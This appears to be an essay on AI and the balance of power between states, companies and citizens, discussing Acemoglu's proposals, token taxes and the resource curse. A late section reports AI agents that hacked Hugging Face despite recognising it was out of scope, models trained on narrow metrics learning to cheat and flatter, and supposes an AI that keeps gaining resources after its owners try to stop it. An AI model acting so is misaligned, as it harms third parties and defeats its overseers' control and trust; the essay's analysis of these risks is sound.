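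The resource curse can leave people well looked after but not free. The people of Oman, for example, have little control over the ruler who provides their hospitals, much like the book's servant with a kind master. Some writers on AI oversimplify the curse, including Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who wrongly write in *Position*, a paper about taxing AI, that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

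Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the curse. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway's experience is good evidence that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. But its government still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and tax offices. No oil state, including Norway, has shown what happens when a government can do without people almost entirely.

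### Power that does not come from work

People can have political power without having jobs. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet politicians in democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because pensioners vote. A court can also protect someone who has never had a job, and shares pay dividends whether or not their owner works. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect AI to replace many or even nearly all workers without ending the economy as we know it. Even those who predict the most automation expect people to remain as owners and consumers.

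Votes, court orders and property rights all need somebody to enforce them. If software has replaced the officials and soldiers who could refuse an illegal order, a president who loses an election might stay in office, and the law would do little to protect citizens without jobs. This suggests that automating the army and the civil service would be more dangerous than automating offices and factories, even if it replaced far fewer workers. Ownership would also give little power to the many people with few shares or none.

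AI could also make it easier for citizens to organise, which would offset the added difficulty society faces in building power. Page points to an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. But an ordinary internet search helped about as much, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI will shift the balance of power.

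Page's other, more promising example is a project that Brazilian activists launched in 2016. It uses software called Rosie to check the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. Citizens rarely have time for the tedious work of checking thousands of receipts, but somebody still has to act on the results. Page adds that AI will help citizens only if it serves the person using it, and if competition and transparency stop AI companies from slanting its output.

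### How much work AI will replace

Acemoglu has long doubted that AI will replace most workers. In a passage that Carvalho quotes from *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson predict that AI will "further lower wages for many people" but not cause mass joblessness. A year later, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, by value, and save about 14% of the cost of each, and multiplied the two figures.

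The method is reasonable, but both inputs came from studies of early language models. AI can now do a far wider range of work, so the estimate is mostly of historical interest. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which forecasts of AI's effect on global GDP range from 1% to 45%. The report treats the low forecasts as unlikely because AI investment had already added 1.3% to US GDP in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI they run replaces workers.

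Evidence about jobs is more relevant. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to that of workers in less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers held up. Irwin and colleagues cite this study but misreport the result as a 16% rise in unemployment. A 16% relative fall in employment is serious for people starting their careers, but it is a long way from a country no longer needing workers.

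Political leverage need not decline in step with employment. If AI does most of the work but depends on a few thousand electricians and chip engineers, a strike by those workers could do more damage than a general strike does today, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

### Taxing AI before it is too late

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process and that companies already use for billing. With a 10% token tax, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, they would inspect the system. A country would collect the tax where people use the AI, so it could do so without AI companies of its own.

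The reason for a new tax is that income from labour may shrink. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when owners of capital get 40% of income, and below 10% when they get 90%.

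A token tax could make up part of that shortfall, but it would do little to keep people in work. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on it. The exemption works against one of their own reasons for taxing automation, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

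Giving citizens money that the state collects from AI would not restore their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on this money, the state gains economic power over them. A government could threaten to cut off a protester's income, and the protester would have no labour or taxes to withhold in return.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon, "before governments lose all incentives to do so". That is sensible, because citizens can still demand conditions on how the money is spent, as Norwegians could when their country found oil. But a later government could change the law, and if it had no need of its people, it could keep the tax and stop sharing the proceeds.

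## Private AI companies and Acemoglu's proposals for checking them

The corridor has two sides, the state and society, and a large AI company doesn't clearly belong to either. It isn't a state because it has no police or courts. It isn't clearly part of society either, even though it is private, because in the theory society means citizens who organise to control the people in power, and a company answers to its owners.

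*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. Universities started the research behind systems such as ChatGPT, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The essay compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army, though it grants that they may not have as much economic or military power.

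### Where a company fits in the theory

An AI company could strengthen the state, as Chinese facial-recognition firms do when they sell to the police. It could capture the state, so that officials use public powers for the company's benefit. Or it could rule people directly, like an employer that monitors its staff all day or the private governments Hammond predicted.

The formal model can represent a company that strengthens the state, because the company's technology adds to state capacity. If a company captured the state, the equations would stay the same, because the company's owners would join or replace the elite that controls the state. Direct rule by a company is harder to represent because it needs a third player. In the numerical example, a society with a capacity of 0.5 can just keep up with a state at the ceiling of 1. If citizens had to use 0.1 of their capacity to resist a company,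 the remaining 0.4 would not be enough, and the country would become despotic. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because citizens can often use the same capacity against both the state and the company, as when a newspaper investigates both a minister and a chief executive.

Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson mostly describe capture. Their *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) recounts how British factory owners became rich and then gained a political voice, while the government stopped their workers from bargaining collectively. It also describes some direct rule, since the factories watched workers closely and gave them little autonomy. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) also covers firms that build surveillance tools for governments, but it mainly criticizes technology leaders for persuading too many other people, including politicians, to accept their plans.

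### The argument of *Power and Progress*

Economists often assume that when machines make workers more productive, wages rise. Acemoglu and Johnson call this the productivity bandwagon and argue that it is unreliable, because an employer decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, not on what the average worker produces. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day, and a new machine lets two people make 150. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 75. But a third worker would add almost nothing, so the factory has no reason to hire one or to raise pay.

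Wages can still rise if technology also creates new tasks for people, or if one industry's growth creates jobs in another. Even then, workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. A review for the Independent Institute quotes the book's two conditions: "improvements in worker marginal productivity and sufficient bargaining power for labor".

In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), Acemoglu says that in the history of technology "not much is automatic or inevitable". For example, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) that carmakers in Japan, South Korea and to some extent Germany redesigned jobs when they brought in robots. This created new tasks that American carmakers did not create. AI offers a similar choice. In testimony to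 the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) described an electrician who uses AI to diagnose rare faults by drawing on similar cases.

The people who make these choices are often those best at persuading others. The book's example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal, whose success there helped him raise money for a canal in Panama that he failed to build. Acemoglu and Johnson want "countervailing forces" to break the technology leaders' "monopoly over agenda setting". A hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) answers that such forces already exist, because the press has turned against the companies, pressure groups campaign against them, and the internet has given ordinary people a louder voice. The review may be right about this opposition, but a group has countervailing power only if it can stop a company or penalize it for continuing, and most critics of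 AI companies can do neither.

### Britain's handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson's example from industrial Britain begins with cotton spinning. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up handloom weaving, which they could do at home for good pay.

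Then factory owners adopted power looms. Between 1806 and 1820, handloom weavers' wages, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half. Within a few decades, several hundred thousand weavers lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions.

The weavers had few ways to fight back. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what is now known as the Peterloo Massacre. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was probably part of the reason. They say gains were widely shared only after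 about 1850, when new kinds of work had spread.

This is strong evidence that a technology can make a large group of workers much poorer and that recovery can take decades. It is weaker evidence that countervailing power ends the damage. The spinners who became weavers in the 1780s had no political power either, and they did well because employers needed them. Unions had gained limited legal status in the 1820s, but Parliament did not give many urban working men the vote until 1867, after the gains had begun to spread. New jobs may have helped workers more than new rights did, at least at first. If AI can also do the new jobs, rights would have to help workers much more than they did in the 1850s.

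### The remedies

*Power and Progress* proposes six remedies that directly concern the power of technology companies. It also calls for more worker training and the repeal of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

| Remedy | What it is meant to change | Which side it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for technology that helps workers | What engineers choose to build | State |
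| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Employers' tax incentive to automate | Neither directly |
| Breaking up large technology firms | The firms' hold on markets and politics | State at first, and society if the firms lose influence |
| Digital advertising tax | A business model built on holding people's attention | State |
| Data rights | Companies' free use of personal data | Society, if people bargain as a group |
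| Worker organisation | Who decides how employers use technology | Society |

To subsidize AI that helps workers, a government has to decide which AI qualifies. Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator would have to inspect how each company uses its AI. Acemoglu said he had never wanted that, and that policy has only "a supporting role" compared with changing what technology entrepreneurs aspire to. But an office that hands out subsidies has to make much the same judgement, and companies would learn to describe almost any product as helpful to workers.

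The argument for taxing labour and machines equally is that the US tax system favours machines. The book puts the average tax on labour at more than 25%, with much lower rates on equipment and software. Suppose a worker and a machine would each do a job for $100,000 before tax. With taxes of 25% on the worker and 5% on the machine, the machine is $20,000 cheaper. Equal taxes would remove that advantage, but they wouldn't save the worker's job if AI could do it for $5,000.

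Breaking up a big AI company would leave each resulting firm with less money for lobbying and fewer markets to dominate. It would not by itself change what the firms build, since five small firms may try just as hard to replace office workers as one big firm.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, compare their advertising tax to the excise taxes that governments put on unhealthy goods. They think a ban on social media would not work in any political system, so they want to make the business less profitable instead. The tax would affect AI companies only if they sell advertising, so a company funded entirely by subscriptions would not pay it.

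One person's data is worth very little to an AI company, so data rights give people leverage only if they can withhold their data together. The Dhaka Courier reports that in 2026 Acemoglu and his colleagues also proposed intellectual-property protection for workers' expertise. Nurses, for example, might then be able to demand payment from a company that trained a medical model on their work.

Worker organisation is the most direct way to strengthen society, because it could give staff a say in how their employer uses AI while the employer still needs them. Acemoglu told Cowen that the old social democracy relied heavily on an industrial working class that no longer exists, but he still favours unions because "labor needs to be represented".

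### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026) puts much of the blame for democracy's troubles on liberals. According to the publisher's description, which appears in *A Conversation on Liberal Democracy* (Bardhan 2026), liberalism set out to challenge power and never adjusted to being the establishment. College-educated elites became dominant, lost touch with everyone else and let inequality grow. Acemoglu proposes instead a "working-class liberalism" that puts shared prosperity first and leaves communities more room for their own values.

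The new book applies the idea of domination from *The Narrow Corridor* to companies as well as states. Acemoglu told Bardhan that people cannot meaningfully take part in markets while somebody dominates them. He wants government and other bodies, including the labour movement, to act as countervailing powers against "economically powerful actors". In June he told Fortune (2026) that the "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly deserved more attention than arguments about capitalism.

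Acemoglu uses "working class" to mean everyone who lives mainly on earnings from the labour market. This group is a large majority today and could easily outvote the owners of AI companies. But if AI replaced most of its work, the group would lose the earnings that define it and much of its leverage. Acemoglu expects businesses to adopt AI fairly slowly, which makes him less worried about this.

Cowen doubts that AI will concentrate power. Many American companies use open models, often from China, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best proprietary ones, so no developer can charge too much. Acemoglu gave a roughly 30% chance, a figure he admitted making up, that the profits will go to chipmakers or firms that build applications rather than to the big model developers. He thinks the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic are instead a sign of a market where the winner takes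 most of it. Cheap open models should protect customers from high prices, but they do less to protect citizens, since an employer can monitor its staff with an open model as easily as with a closed one. A dominant chipmaker would also be powerful.

### Distorted intelligence and the exchange with Gans

Acemoglu (2026) criticises the companies' training methods in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, published in October 2026 after appearing in September as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*. He argues that companies train models to score well on crude measures such as user approval or completed tasks, and that the models learn to cheat and flatter as a result. His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the hack was out of scope, but they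 went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. He wants measures that are harder to game, and models that stay within defined domains such as legal work. He also asks whose objectives AI should serve, since the leaders of AI companies have different goals than American workers or people in poor countries do.

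In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) responds to this article and to a series of questions Acemoglu posted on Twitter. Gans agrees that the people who train models impose their own choices on everyone else. But he points out that Acemoglu asks whose objectives matter and then proposes a remedy for a different problem, models that misbehave. He adds that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted. He mainly objects to "walls on use" because they would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as people have learned to do with each other's flaws. He admits to a bias, because strict rules would probably rule out an AI startup he has an interest in.

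Gans is right about the mismatch. A company that owned a hundred narrow models for law, medicine and so on could be as powerful as one that owned a single general model. Acemoglu's best answer, which he gave Cowen, is that domain-specific models would allow real decentralisation. That would follow if small firms could build good ones without depending on a large company. Gans's alternative also has a weakness, because people manage each other's flaws with the help of courts and employers, which can identify and punish offenders, and these institutions do not yet fit AI agents. Dealing with harms afterwards also requires countervailing power, since somebody outside the AI company must be able to find out what happened and hold the company accountable.

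Acemoglu also argues that if AI will transform jobs, science and politics, democratic institutions should decide its direction, not experts alone. He is not convinced by the reply that most citizens don't understand AI well enough, and that competition and enlightened company leaders will keep it on a good path. Voters can decide whether their country should have nuclear power without understanding reactor physics, and the same is true of many decisions about AI.

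### Criticism from *The Economist* and from the left

In August 2026 *The Economist* called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". According to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), the magazine found his approach to AI pessimistic and unspecific. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes a passage from the article in which an unnamed economist accuses Acemoglu of using his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed". Acemoglu replied on the magazine's letters page.

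Smith's own criticism is more useful. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu and three co-authors find that places with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult or in wages, and they attribute this to labour-saving technology. Smith asks how that fits with Acemoglu's warnings that automation pushes wages down. Both could be true if automation helps workers where they are scarce and hurts them where they are plentiful, and Acemoglu told Cowen something close to this. But if firms automate because labour is scarce, as the paper suggests, ordinary prices steer technology, and persuasive visionaries matter less than *Power and Progress* suggests.

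*Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, defended Acemoglu against *The Economist* but agreed that his proposals are "all too vague". Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), a review of the new book, argues for a fuller account of class, worker organisation, how institutions come about and whose power they entrench. The charge of vagueness is unfair to the advertising tax but fair to worker organisation, the remedy that matters most for the corridor. An office worker whom AI could replace next year has little leverage over an employer, and in his interviews about the book Acemoglu explains why workers need power much better than he explains how they could get it.

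### Whether the remedies could make the state too strong

Most of the remedies rely on the state, so they could give the government too much power over AI companies. A government that can dismantle an AI company can also threaten to do so unless the company helps it watch its citizens. The company's help would strengthen the state, and the public might not notice because the deal could look like a successful negotiation.

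Acemoglu accepts part of this objection. He told Bardhan that the state often over-regulates, especially when it lacks broad coalition support or becomes ideologically extreme. In the numerical example, the same jump in state power ended in despotism only where society was too weak to catch up, which supports his emphasis on a coalition. New powers over AI companies are therefore safer in a country that builds up its unions and civic groups first, or at least at the same time. Sweden's coalition of workers and farmers did something similar when it built the welfare state.

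The form of the power also matters. A court that orders a break-up has to give reasons in public and is largely uninvolved once the case ends, whereas an office that hands out subsidies every year keeps companies dependent on its goodwill. At present, though, governments may be too weak to use even the powers they have. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when they try to apply existing laws to technology companies. Doing nothing is also risky, because a company that captured the state would gain control of its police and courts.

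### AI as a fourth actor

Even a third player may not be enough, and in *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI. They trace five kinds of power among them: economic, epistemic (power over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They want checks and balances among all four actors. They include AI because some systems already do what institutions do, such as screening job applicants, deciding on loans and choosing what information people see. They do not claim that AI is conscious or that it should count as a person, and they limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies.

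Treating enterprises as a separate actor clearly improves on the corridor's two sides, state and society, because it lets the theory describe a company that captures the state or dominates its workers. The case for treating AI as an actor is weaker, at least for systems like these. A bank that uses AI to turn down a loan chose the system, profits from it and can switch it off. If the law treated the AI as the decision-maker, the bank might escape blame.

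An actor in the corridor also has to build up its own capacity and use it against others, which a loan-scoring system cannot do. The agents that hacked Hugging Face came closer, since they did something harmful outside their instructions, but they were still working on a task OpenAI had set. AI would need its own place in the theory if it could keep gaining money, computing power or human allies after its owners tried to stop it. Most of Acemoglu's remedies would do little against such a system, because they work by changing companies' incentives and workers' bargaining power.
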